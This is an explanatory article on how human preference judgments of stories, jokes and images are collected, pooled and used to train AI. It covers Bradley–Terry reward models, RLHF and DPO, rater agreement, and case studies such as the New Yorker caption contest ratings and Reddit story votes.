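# Human preference data for art, humour and writing: how it is collected, pooled and used to train AI

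## How a person's choice becomes a training signal

Human preference data are records of which works people liked better. For stories, jokes and pictures, a record can be a reader's choice between two paragraphs, a score out of five for a joke, an upvote or an editor's acceptance. Each is a preference judgment, and the person who makes it is a rater, paid or not. AI developers use large collections of these judgments to train programs that generate text and images, and to compare those programs.

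Preference training became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists it as one of three methods in "post-training", the work developers do on a language model after it has learned to predict text from the internet. The other two are training the model to imitate example answers and using reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result. Preference training mostly shapes style, tone and other qualities that are hard to put into numbers.

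### Why creative work needs preference data

A program can check a sum or run a piece of code, but no program can check whether a story is good. In February 2025 Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, and both wrote tidy poems with the same title. Neither poem is correct or incorrect, so someone has to read both to decide which is better, and the next reader may choose differently.

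In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) define a creative field as one where people such as editors, juries and voters, rather than fixed criteria, decide what a work is worth. By that definition even mathematics is partly creative, since mathematicians decide which proofs win prizes. Not every quality of a creative work is a matter of taste, however. *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (2026), a study of expert judgments of AI-made work, separates fairly checkable standards, such as whether a design is readable and follows the request, from judgments about style, tone and direction. Experts tended to agree more on the checkable standards, but the difference was not clear-cut.

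### From a choice to a score

In an invented example, a prompt asks for the opening of a story about a man who returns a library book forty years late, and a language model writes two versions.

Opening A: "The book was due on 9 March 1986. Dennis carried it under his coat, as if somebody might still want to steal it."

Opening B: "Time has a way of catching up with us all. For Dennis it came as a book, its pages heavy with forgotten dreams."

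A preference pair is two works made for the same prompt, with one marked as preferred. When a reader chooses between two texts, the dataset stores the prompt, both texts and the reader's choice, but not the reasons for it.

With thousands of such pairs a developer can train a reward model, a model that gives a new work a score. The usual starting point is a language model whose last layer, the part that predicts the next word, the developer replaces with one that outputs a single number. But the data contain choices and no scores, so something has to connect the two. The standard connection is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that gives each work one score and turns the difference between two scores into the chance that a rater prefers one to the other:

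P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two openings. If the scores are equal, the formula predicts that raters choose A 50% of the time. This rises to 73% if A scores 1 point higher than B, 88% if it scores 2 points higher, and 95% if it scores 3 points higher.

The formula's predictions depend only on the gap between two scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding the same amount to every score for a given prompt changes none of the predicted choices. So if a library-book story scores 3 and a goldfish poem written for a different prompt scores 2, the comparisons give no reason to call the story better, because nobody compared the two. The formula also requires a consistency that real readers may lack. If opening A leads opening B by 1 point and B leads a third opening by 1 point,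 the formula predicts that readers will choose A over the third 88% of the time. A single shared score can also misrepresent readers whose tastes are divided.

Training consists of reducing a quantity known as the loss. For each pair, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the choice the reader actually made:

loss = −log( 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_chosen − r_rejected))) )

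Suppose the reader chose A, but before training the reward model scores A at 0.2 and B at 0.6. These scores imply a 40% chance that the reader would choose A, which gives a loss of 0.91. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise A's score and lower B's. If the scores later reach 1.1 and 0.1, the predicted chance is 73% and the loss falls to 0.31. Each pair pushes the scores apart in proportion to the probability the model gives to the option the reader rejected, 60% at first and 27% later, so pairs that the model already predicts well have less influence.

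After training on enough pairs, the reward model can score openings that no one has judged, but it is harder to tell which features raise its scores. It may respond to concrete detail or merely to short sentences. If readers tended to choose openings that had both, relying on either feature would lower the loss.

Raters can also judge more than two works at a time. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, raters ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt. A ranking of four gives six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine gives thirty-six, so raters produce more comparisons for each prompt they read.

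### From a score to a trained generator

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that a reward model scores highly. The generator writes many new openings for the library-book prompt, the reward model scores each one, and a training algorithm makes the high-scoring kind more probable and the low-scoring kind less. Pushed far enough, this goes wrong, because the reward model only approximates what readers like. Lambert describes the typical course: the score keeps climbing while the quality of the output peaks and then declines, often into wordiness and stock phrases. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

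reward in training = r(x, y) − β × log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Here x is the prompt and y is the text. π(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained writes that text, π_ref(y|x) is the same probability for the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. When β is 0.1, an opening that has become twenty times more likely since training began loses 0.3 points. The average of the logarithm over the model's outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

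An early experiment with fiction shows what the penalty is for. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 continue short excerpts from books, and paid raters to pick the best of four continuations for cheerfulness or for vivid description. Raters preferred the continuations from a model trained on 5,000 of these choices to the original model's in 86% of comparisons. Collecting 20,000 choices brought almost no further gain. The raters had judged only style, so the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. The penalty also preserved some variety and kept the generator close to the kind of text the reward model could score accurately. The final judges, however, came from the same labelling company as the raters who supplied the training data. Ziegler and colleagues note that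 such a test shows that the model fits those raters' judgments well, but not whether the judgments capture what matters.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the generator on preference pairs directly, without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues derived it by working out which generator would maximize the RLHF objective, including the penalty. That generator is the starting model with each text's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Rearranging this gives a text's score in terms of the two models' probabilities: r = β × log(π/π_ref), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The extra term cancels when two openings for the same prompt are compared, so the difference in their scores can go into the Bradley–Terry formula. If a reader chose opening A over opening B, training raises A's probability relative to B's,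 with each measured against the starting model. If A has become twice as likely and B half as likely, with β at 0.1, the implied score gap is 0.14 and the predicted chance that the reader chooses A is about 53%. DPO is much simpler to run than RLHF, though Lambert judges its results to be slightly worse. He also notes that training often lowers the probability of both texts, the rejected one by more. Some researchers suspect that the lost probability goes to kinds of output that no rater ever saw.

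Best-of-n sampling leaves the generator unchanged. The generator writes n openings, say sixteen, and the program shows the user only the one that the reward model scores highest. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) did this with pictures in *Pick-a-Pic*. They generated many images from slight variations of a prompt and kept the one that scored highest on a reward model trained on app users' choices. Human raters preferred the selected images to the image generator's ordinary output 71% of the time. Every request costs more, since someone must pay for the discarded versions too. Rejection sampling, a related method, trains the generator on the highest-scoring versions, so that later requests need only one attempt.

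### Kinds of judgment

The same formulas apply no matter who made the choice or why, but the data differ. Spangher and colleagues distinguish elicited judgments, which people give because researchers or a company asked for them, from found judgments, which people made for their own reasons and researchers collected later. The reader who chose opening A in a labelling task gave an elicited judgment. If the two openings had appeared on a forum and received 900 and 12 upvotes, those votes would be found judgments, and a researcher could turn them into the same preference pair.

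With elicited judgments, the researcher controls the comparison. The reader has to look at two texts that answer the same prompt, shown in random order, but may not care about them. Found judgments exist in enormous numbers and come from people with something at stake, or at least an interest, but they are also influenced by things outside the text, such as the time of day at which someone posted a story. Some collections have features of both kinds. Kirstain and colleagues elicited judgments by asking users of an image app to choose between two pictures, but the users had written the prompts themselves and wanted the pictures. Human raters can also be replaced by an LLM judge, a language model prompted to say which of several works is better. According to Lambert, most of the popular datasets for DPO and similar methods now consist of judgments made this way.

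A second distinction is between stated preference, which is what someone reports liking, for instance in a survey, and revealed preference, which is what they choose when shown actual works. Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LiteraryTaste*, collected both from the same readers and found that the survey answers were of limited use in predicting the choices. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, looked for the same gap in ordinary chatbot answers. They used a public dataset in which 1,396 people first said how much seven qualities, including creativity, mattered to them, and then rated 29,347 responses. People who gave a quality high priority favoured models that other participants saw as strong on it, but not individual responses that scored higher on a computed measure of it. Features the survey never mentioned, such as length and formatting, correlated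 with the ratings at least as strongly as the computed measures did. Those measures may explain part of the gap, since counting features of a text is a crude way to capture creativity. Still, training on stated preferences will produce a different model from training on revealed ones.

People can either rate a single work with a number or pick the better of two. Ratings hold more information in principle, because two openings rated 5 and 1 differ more than two rated 4 and 3. But a harsh reader may give a 3 to a work that a generous reader gives a 5, and Ziegler and colleagues found in early trials that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained numbers, while comparisons proved almost as useful. Chung and colleagues chose pairs because a reader can pick a favourite without explaining or quantifying anything. When Kirstain and colleagues tested several versions of their app, raters agreed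 more when shown two images with a "tie" button than when shown two without one or asked to choose among four. The researchers recorded a tie as half a preference for each image.

Developers can convert ratings into pairs by marking the higher-rated work as preferred, but this discards the size of the difference. Graded comparisons lose the same information when they are simplified. Lambert describes an early Anthropic project in which raters marked their preference on an eight-point scale, from strongly A to strongly B, and the developers reduced every answer to A or B before training.

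### Measuring agreement

How much one reader's choice tells about the next reader's depends on how far they agree. Raw percentages mislead here, because two people who flip coins over a series of pairs will agree on half of them. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Suppose two readers judge 100 pairs like the library-book openings, and each picks the left-hand text about half the time, so that chance agreement is 50%. If they agree on 57 pairs, kappa is (0.57 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.14. In this example, knowing one reader's choice raises the chance of correctly guessing the other's from 50% to 57%.

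Chance agreement depends on the task. In the book-excerpt experiment, raters chose among four continuations, so random picks would agree 25% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another on about 60% of their test questions, a kappa of roughly 0.47. On the cheerfulness task, they agreed with the hired raters only 38% of the time, a kappa of about 0.17. Lopsided choices also change chance agreement. If two readers each pick the human-written text over the machine-written one 80% of the time, they will agree on 68% of pairs by chance.

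Kappa may be low because the raters were careless, because the two texts were nearly equal, or because the raters judged carefully but had different tastes. More training data can average out careless errors but not a difference in taste, so someone has to decide which taste the label will record. They do this by choosing a pooling rule, the method that combines many people's judgments into one label, score or ranking.

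The training procedure receives none of this, only two texts and a mark showing which one the person preferred. To know what a model has learned from such marks, one has to know who made the judgments and how the dataset's makers gathered and combined them.

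## The New Yorker caption contest: 284 million ratings of jokes

The American magazine *The New Yorker* regularly prints a cartoon without a caption and invites readers to write one. Its editors choose three finalists from the entries. Researchers, mostly at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the University of Washington, collected readers' ratings of the entries for about eight years. In *Humor in AI*, Zhang, Jain and colleagues (2024) released 284,183,913 of these ratings, covering more than 2.2 million captions from 365 contests.

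All the entries in a contest respond to the same cartoon, so any difference in their ratings can come only from the captions and the readers who happened to see them.

### How readers rated the captions

A contest draws about 6,000 captions. Editors remove some, and the rest go onto a web page that shows a visitor the cartoon, one caption and three buttons marked "unfunny", "somewhat funny" and "funny", which count as 1, 2 and 3 points. After each click, the page shows another caption. Hardly anyone will rate them all, so a program chooses which caption each visitor sees next.

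Picking captions at random would put most of the clicks on weak jokes, so the researchers used a multi-armed bandit. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown payouts, who has to divide limited coins between trying out machines and playing the one that has paid best so far. Here the captions are the machines and the readers' clicks are the coins.

The bandit followed an upper confidence bound rule. For each caption, such a rule works out the highest average that the caption might still plausibly turn out to have, and the page shows the caption for which this figure is largest. A textbook version, adapted to a scale from 1 to 3, is:

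priority = average rating + 2 × √(2 ln t / n)

Here n is the number of ratings the caption has received, t is the total number of ratings for all captions in the contest, and ln is the natural logarithm. The 2 in front of the root is the difference between the highest and lowest possible ratings. The added term is large for a caption with few ratings and shrinks as the caption receives more.

Suppose a contest has only three captions and 1,000 ratings so far:

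| Caption | Ratings | Average | Added term | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 1.70 | 0.30 | 2.00 |
| B | 300 | 1.60 | 0.43 | 2.03 |
| C | 100 | 1.20 | 0.74 | 1.94 |

The next visitor sees B. Caption A has the better average, but B has fewer ratings and could still be funnier. If the visitor clicks "unfunny", B's average drops to 1.598, but its priority is still slightly higher than A's. Ten "unfunny" clicks in a row would put A's priority above B's again. C isn't shown yet, but its priority rises slowly as t grows, so the page will eventually show it again.

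The average score was 1.21, so at least 79% of the ratings must have been "unfunny". Even good captions average well below 3. *Generating humor with information-theoretic reward signals* (Lange, 2026), a master's thesis that used the contest data, gives the example of a cartoon of two sharks talking, one with a mannequin in its teeth. The caption "I had the tailor over for lunch" averaged 2.015.

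### Whose sense of humour the data record

The raters followed one magazine's cartoon contest and liked it enough to click through the entries. Their ratings are mostly found judgments, since they voted for their own amusement on entries in a real contest. But the researchers' program chose which entries each reader saw, which gives the data some of the control of an elicited collection.

In *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe the contest's humour as full of cultural references, subtle wordplay and implied backstories. They warn that results from the contest may not carry over to other kinds of humour or other cultures. The editors' screening narrows the humour further. The captions they removed have no ratings, so a model trained on the data never learns how readers would have judged them.

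### What uneven sampling does to the scores

The bandit collected more ratings for the better captions. Captions in the top 5% of their contest received about 821 ratings each, and those in the bottom half about 85. The top 5% received nearly a third of all the ratings in the dataset, roughly as many as the bottom half, which contains ten times as many captions.

As a result, some scores are more precise than others. If readers' ratings of a caption typically vary by half a point, the standard error of its average score is half a point divided by the square root of the number of ratings. That is about 0.02 points for a caption with 821 ratings and 0.05 for one with 85. This suits a magazine that wants to find a winner, but it is less suitable for training a reward model, which also has to identify bad jokes, because the lowest-ranked captions have the least precise scores.

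The sampling also biases some averages downwards. Suppose two captions are equally funny, but the first few readers who see one click "unfunny", while the first few who see the other are amused. The bandit keeps showing the second caption, and later ratings correct its inflated average. It shows the first much less often, so that caption gets fewer ratings that could raise its average. Some low-ranked captions are probably there because of a poor start, though with dozens of ratings each the error should usually be small.

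Because many captions had few ratings, Spangher and colleagues kept only those with at least 100 votes. This left 11,010 of the original 18,750 captions, which had a median of 123 votes each. They then labelled each caption by whether it scored above or below the median for its contest. The minimum removes the least reliable averages, but it also keeps more of the captions that the bandit favoured, so a "below-median" caption in their data may well be better than a typical contest entry.

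Ranks also need careful interpretation. Several tests described below use captions ranked about 1,000th as the weak ones, but in a contest with 6,000 entries, the 1,000th caption is still in the top sixth, and the 300th is at the edge of the top 5%.

### From ratings to preference pairs

Readers rated one caption at a time, but reward models and DPO need pairs, so Zhang and colleagues made pairs by comparing average ratings. They marked one caption as preferred only if its average was at least three combined standard deviations above the other's. "Standard deviation" must mean the uncertainty of each average here. If it meant the spread of individual ratings, two typical captions would need averages more than two points apart, which is impossible on a scale from 1 to 3.

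Two captions with 821 ratings each need a gap of about 0.07 points to form a pair, while two with 85 ratings each need about 0.23. So the rule accepts much smaller gaps among the best captions than among the poor ones. These figures assume a typical spread of half a point and combine the two captions' errors in the usual way (the square root of the sum of their squares).

It discards close calls, which keeps chance differences from becoming labels. It also puts jokes that divide people at a disadvantage. If a third of readers find a caption funny and the rest find it unfunny, its ratings are more spread out than those of a caption most people find mildly amusing, so it needs a bigger lead to count as the winner.

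Readers can also disagree a lot even when the difference between two averages is reliable. In an invented example, 65% of readers call caption A unfunny, 30% somewhat funny and 5% funny, for an average of 1.40. Caption B gets 82%, 16% and 2%, for an average of 1.20. With enough ratings, this difference easily passes the test, and the dataset records only that A is preferred. Yet if one randomly chosen reader rates A and another rates B, they will give the same score 58% of the time, usually "unfunny". A will get the higher score 30% of the time and B 12%.

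### The editor, the crowd workers and the models of 2024

Zhang and colleagues tested how well people could tell captions in the top ten of a contest from captions ranked about 1,000th. A former *New Yorker* cartoon editor picked the higher-ranked caption 94% of the time. Crowd workers, people paid to do small tasks online, picked it about 60% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, so correcting for chance gives a kappa of 0.88 for the editor and roughly 0.2 for the workers.

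The contest readers' votes define the correct answer in this test, so a score measures how closely someone's taste matches theirs. A low score doesn't mean that a crowd worker had no sense of humour. The editor had chosen cartoons for the magazine's readers, while many of the workers may never have read the magazine.

Zhang and colleagues also used the data to train a language model with 7 billion parameters to write captions. They compared supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example captions, with RLHF, DPO and best-of-n sampling. They concluded that the results showed the limits of methods such as RLHF and DPO on creative tasks. DPO made the model's captions more diverse, although preference training more often reduces diversity.

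These comparisons between training methods are weaker evidence than the tests with people because GPT models judged them. When researchers showed variants of GPT-4 a top-ten caption and one ranked about 1,000th, the models picked the top-ten caption only about 67% of the time. A small difference between two training methods could easily reflect the GPT models' preferences more than readers' preferences.

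Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in 2024, was one of the strongest chatbots then available. Crowd workers preferred its captions to the top ten human captions 35% of the time, while the editor preferred them 1.6% of the time.

Against the top ten, Claude's captions did about as well with the workers as a human caption ranked 1,000th, or slightly worse. The workers picked Claude's caption 35% of the time, and when both captions were by people, they picked the lower-ranked one about 40% of the time. The editor's choices were consistent with this: he picked Claude's captions 1.6% of the time and the 1,000th-ranked captions 6% of the time. The comparison is rough because the two tests were not the same, but raters who choose almost at random will push any result towards 50%, which helps the weaker competitor.

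### Teaching a model the readers' taste

Zhou and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the 2024 dataset, asked why language models were so poor at picking the readers' favourites. They considered three possible causes: the model misinterprets the cartoon, it fails to identify the joke, or it identifies the joke but its preferences differ from the readers'.

The first two mattered somewhat. GPT-4o's descriptions of 89 out of 379 cartoons contained errors. In one case, it described a turtle facing a snake, but the cartoon showed two snakes, one of them swallowing an animal. Correcting the descriptions raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the easier pairs (top ten against about 1,000th) from 70% to 73%. The researchers then had o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, explain why each caption was funny. A humour expert found that more than 85% of its explanations captured the joke. Giving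 GPT-4o these explanations raised its accuracy to 76%.

So the model still chose the less popular caption about a quarter of the time, even when it was told what was in the picture and why the joke worked. Telling it whose taste to imitate hardly helped. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to answer as a lawyer, a literature student, a *New Yorker* reader and several other people. It scored 73.5% both with no persona and as Bob Mankoff, the magazine's former cartoon editor and the creator of the contest. The personas also agreed with one another suspiciously often. The model's answers as a computer science PhD matched those of its other personas 88% of the time.

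Training on the readers' choices worked much better. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 5,580 pairs from 279 cartoons and tested it on 100 others. They reported 82.4% accuracy in a February 2025 preprint and 84.7% in the version published that November. The table gives the published figures.

| Who chose | Top ten vs about 1,000th | About 30th vs about 300th |
|---|---|---|
| Five experts, average | 78.0% | 61.6% |
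| Five experts, majority vote | 84.0% | 66.0% |
| Best expert (Mankoff) | 85.3% | 68.0% |
| o3, prompted | 67.0% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 71.3% | 56.2% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 79.4% | 59.7% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned, with explanations | 84.7% | 63.0% |

There are only 5,580 training pairs, close to the 5,000 choices that Ziegler and colleagues used to change the style of GPT-2's fiction. But each caption's rank is based on many readers' votes, so these labels are far less noisy than the same number of single choices would be.

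Zhou and colleagues say that the model matches world-renowned experts, and the two scores on the easier pairs are close, but the tests differed somewhat. The experts, who included cartoonists, editors and podcast hosts, saw the actual cartoons from 50 contests, and their easier pairs always compared the top-ranked caption with the 1,000th. The model was given corrected descriptions of all 100 test cartoons, with captions from anywhere in the top ten. More importantly, the model had been trained on thousands of examples of what these readers like, while the experts chose the caption they found funnier themselves. The result shows that the readers' taste is consistent enough to learn, but not that the model has an expert's judgment of jokes in general.

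Experts' taste can also differ from the readers'. *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist* (Vural, Kukul and colleagues, 2026) reports that an expert caption writer agreed with the readers on only 60% of the easier pairs and 40% of the harder ones. Mankoff, a co-author of both papers, agrees with them much more often, perhaps because the contest's readers grew used to the kind of cartoon he published.

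Vural and colleagues trained models to reason through a cartoon before choosing a caption. The models first learn from discussions among caption writers and from editors' analyses, then from worked examples of identifying what is odd in the scene and deciding which caption makes sense of it. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards them for choosing the caption that readers preferred. When they choose correctly, an LLM judge can add to the reward for reasoning that refers to the important details in the drawing and follows caption writers' advice on style. The largest model, with 72 billion parameters, picked the readers' favourite 76.1% of the time on an older benchmark from 2023, more often than non-experts and every other model in the comparison. That benchmark draws its pairs differently, so the figure does not show that this method is worse than Zhou and colleagues' fine-tuning.

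### From judging captions to writing them

A model that predicts what readers will find funny might also be useful for training another model to write humour. Zhou and colleagues suggest this use for their judge model. Lange tested the idea with a different judge in a thesis finished in June 2026 and found no improvement.

Lange trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on the contest ratings and fine-tuned an open-weight Qwen3 model on highly rated human captions to generate new ones. Lange then trained this generator with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method in which the generator writes several captions for the same cartoon and becomes more likely to produce those that score above the group's average. The reward combined the humour score with a second measure that favours captions that are surprising but still relevant to the cartoon. Some versions produced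 captions no funnier than those of the fine-tuned model, while others drifted into text that scored well but made little sense. Switching to DPO or to PPO, the algorithm developers have used most often for RLHF, did not help.

The reward model seems to have been the weak point. For one cartoon, readers preferred the caption "Pachydermatologists", which works only if the reader sees the hunters in the drawing as parasites on an animal's skin. The reward model scored it at −0.86 and gave 0.93 to "I prefer it to the spray." By the Bradley–Terry formula, those scores imply a 14% chance that a reader would choose "Pachydermatologists" over the other caption. The scores also depended on things unrelated to humour. When Lange removed @ signs from 642 captions, 70.5% scored higher.

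In 920 rankings, people compared a human caption, one from the fine-tuned model and one from the model after GRPO. They strongly preferred the human captions and did not rate the GRPO captions above the fine-tuned ones. For one cartoon, the human caption was "The turnoff to the Salt Lake is in Utah. This is Kansas." Both versions of the model joked about what the GPS had said.

Lange's experiments are not enough to support the conclusion that funny captions require world knowledge and reasoning that preference labels do not contain. Zhou and colleagues used a stronger model and written explanations, and their judge learned the readers' taste fairly well from the same kind of labels. A better judge might have given Lange's generator something useful to learn from.

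*Hybrid humor* (June 2026), another comparison of machine and human captions, is more favourable to the machine captions. It found that GPT-4o sometimes missed irony, cultural references or the context of the cartoon, but occasionally improved on the original joke. It recommends that cartoonists use AI for ideas but keep control of the final caption. GPT-4o was already two years old by then, and neither this study nor Lange's thesis tested the leading models of late 2026. How those models would compare with a contest's top ten human captions is still unknown, and Claude 3 Opus's results are too old to answer the question.

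### Jokes to order at SemEval-2026

More recent models did enter a public competition for a different kind of joke. SemEval's *MWAHAHA* (2025), short for "Models Write Automatic Humor And Humans Annotate", set the rules for the first humour-writing task at SemEval, a yearly series of competitions in language processing. Entrants built systems to write short jokes in English, Spanish or Chinese. Each joke had to contain two words that rarely occur together or respond to a given news headline, so that a system could not repeat a joke from the web. In another part of the competition, the systems wrote English captions for short animated images. The organisers supplied no labelled examples of good jokes.

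Unlike in the caption contest, a voter saw two jokes written for the same prompt and chose the funnier. Anyone on the internet could vote, and according to the MWAHAHA results page, the organisers also paid raters through Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies. The organisers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the votes to give each system one rating, and resampled the votes to estimate how uncertain each rating was. They gave the same rank to systems that the votes could not separate.

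*SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Castro, Chiruzzo and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to which 37 teams submitted systems. Some used reinforcement learning or elaborate prompts based on theories of humour, and many generated a large number of jokes and chose among them. The organisers' baseline used simple prompts with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast and fairly cheap Google model, and tied for first place in every part of the competition.

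*Imfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Tikhonov and Ivanov, 2026) describes one of the systems level with the baseline. The system ranked first in English and Chinese and second in Spanish. It treated the task as a selection problem. For each prompt, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 produced 50 candidate jokes, and a preference model picked one, much as in best-of-n sampling. In English the system's rating was 1041, with a 95% interval from 1009 to 1064. On the usual scale for such ratings, a lead of 55 points, the width of that interval, would mean winning about 58% of the votes. With margins this narrow, the competition could not show whether selection had made the jokes funnier than the baseline's.

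Preference training brought no clear gain on these prompts either. *HumorGen* (2026) compared 15 models on 50 of the competition's headlines. GPT-5 came first, and a specially trained 7-billion-parameter model came fourth. A version that had also gone through DPO came fifth, but the gap between the two was small enough to be chance. Llama 3.3, another language model, judged the results, so the ranking may not match what people would choose. Tikhonov and Ivanov tested the simplest kind of LLM judge, which is asked only which of two jokes is better, on three collections of human joke preferences. It agreed with people on 32% to 41% of pairs, worse than a coin toss.

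Their own preference model did better by describing each pair of jokes in terms of 17 features, such as wordplay or a clear punchline, and learning how much weight people gave to each. They trained separate versions on Reddit votes, paid raters' choices and 2,543 comparisons from their own website, where visitors chose between machine-written jokes. The version trained on Reddit votes predicted other Reddit votes with 83% accuracy, but it predicted the paid raters' choices with only 52% accuracy and the website visitors' choices with 51%.

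## Reddit story votes as training labels

Researchers have also trained models to judge fiction using Reddit votes. On r/WritingPrompts, a forum with 18.9 million subscribers, someone posts an idea for a story, other users reply with stories, and readers upvote the ones they like. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) turned these votes into 43,827 preference pairs for training reward models and 2,480 for testing them. Spangher and colleagues later used votes from the same forum to compare trained models with written criteria.

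### From votes to pairs

The training stories date from before 2023 and the test stories from 2023 onwards. Fein and colleagues dropped stories shorter than 50 words or longer than 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words). They also dropped stories with fewer than ten upvotes, because a few votes could easily reverse the ranking of two such stories.

They then paired stories written for the same prompt. The gap in upvotes had to be at least 25% of the winner's total, so a story with 10 upvotes could lose to one with 14 but not to one with 13. The winner also had to have been posted later. An earlier story has more time to collect votes and may lead for that reason alone.

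Suppose two people answer the library-book prompt. The first posts a story at 9 a.m. and gets 40 upvotes, and the second posts at 1 p.m. and gets 90. The gap is 56% of the winner's total and the later story leads, so the pair passes. If the 9 a.m. story had 900 upvotes and the 1 p.m. story 40, the pair would fail despite the larger gap, because the first story had four more hours to collect votes. Readers may still have preferred the earlier story. The rule discards many sound preferences to remove the doubtful ones.

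In the remaining pairs, the longer story won 65% of the time, so a reward model could have predicted the winner fairly well by choosing the longer story. The timing rule may have added to this, since long stories take longer to write and are probably posted later. The researchers sorted the pairs into 100 groups by difference in length, then deleted pairs until each group had as many longer winners as shorter ones. For example, if 300 winners were about 200 words longer than their rivals and 160 were about 200 words shorter, the researchers would delete 140 of the pairs in which the longer story won.

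To check the rules, Fein and colleagues trained small reward models on looser versions of the data. A model trained on 395,000 pairs that ignored posting time agreed with 65% of the test pairs. Another, trained on 1.03 million pairs that followed the timing rule but were unbalanced in length, reached 70% and usually chose the longer story. The same small model did better when trained on LitBench's 43,827 pairs, but it had an advantage because the test pairs had gone through the same filters. The experiment shows that the filters help a model predict filtered votes, but it doesn't test whether those votes are closer to what readers like.

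### How well models predict the votes

Fein and colleagues tested ten LLM judges. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, agreeing with the votes on 73% of pairs. The larger models from OpenAI and DeepSeek scored about 70%, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 58%. The researchers gave each judge every pair in both orders, because LLM judges often favour a text for its position. They also tried six prompts, three of which were instructions to predict Reddit's votes, and kept the best one for each model family.

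Training on the votes raised agreement to 78%, both for a Bradley–Terry reward model built on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama and for a language model trained to answer only "A" or "B". When the researchers trained the language model to explain its choice before answering, using explanations written by GPT-4.1, its accuracy fell to 72%. GPT-4.1 agreed with the votes only 70% of the time, so the model may have learned some of GPT-4.1's preferences along with its explanations.

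These LLM judges date from early 2025 or before. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six publicly available reward models on LitBench's test pairs, and they scored between 57% and 70%. It also trained a judge to write critiques covering the points a human critic would raise. The best version of this judge also scored about 70%, although its training data included some LitBench pairs among many other kinds. Neither comparison covers the leading chatbots of late 2026, which may do better.

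Fein and colleagues also read 50 pairs of stories and often found a twist or a joke in the winner. One prompt was to write a twist ending in 50 words or fewer. In the winning story, a singer bows to thunderous applause, then pours out the shampoo and washes her hair. Losing stories often seemed dry or confusing, but grammatical mistakes were seldom the main problem.

A simple model using 32 automatically extracted features predicted 61% of the votes. Stories did better when they described the main character's private thoughts or had witty dialogue, and worse when they stopped to explain an invented world. Fein and colleagues take this as evidence that the votes reflect the quality of the writing. It does show that the text matters, but because every feature came from the text, the analysis could not detect how much the author's reputation or the story's place on the page affected the votes.

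### The reward model and new readers

A model that predicts Reddit votes on human stories may not predict which machine-written stories people prefer. To test this, the researchers had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and used the reward model to pick the best and worst of each set. They recruited 46 people in the United States and Britain through Prolific, and between 10 and 13 of them compared each pair. These raters chose the story the reward model had picked as best 56.4% of the time. The 2025 preprint gave 57% against 41%, and reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on these stories.

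The result is positive but weak, given that the two stories came from opposite ends of a ranking of 64, where a good judge should find the largest differences. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, 56.4% corresponds to a gap of only 0.26 points. The study collected at most about 520 judgments, and even if all were independent, the true figure could plausibly lie between about 52% and 61%. As in the caption tests, disagreement among the raters may also have pulled the result towards 50%.

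The model did even worse on five public test sets that mostly compare edited drafts of machine-written text, many of them with expert labels. It scored between 47% and 54% on four and 67% on the fifth. It seems to have learned preferences that carry over only partly to other readers and other kinds of text, like the joke model that predicted Reddit votes but not paid raters' choices.

### What an upvote records besides liking

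A Reddit story's upvotes are a total, whereas a caption's score in *The New Yorker*'s contest is an average over everyone who rated it. The total does not show how many people read the story without voting. If 90 of 2,000 readers upvote one story and 40 of 200 upvote another, the first has more than twice as many upvotes, even though readers of the second were over four times as likely to upvote it.

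How many people read a story depends on when the author posts it, how popular the prompt becomes, and whether people already follow the author. It also depends on earlier votes, because Reddit usually shows well-rated replies near the top. A few early upvotes can therefore bring a story more readers, some of whom will vote too.

Earlier votes can affect later ones more directly. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* summarises an experiment by Muchnik and colleagues on a site similar to Reddit. They randomly gave each of more than 100,000 new comments a fake upvote, a fake downvote or neither. Comments that started with a fake upvote were more likely to receive real ones. Comments that started with a fake downvote received more downvotes but also more upvotes, so their final scores were about the same as those of comments given no fake vote.

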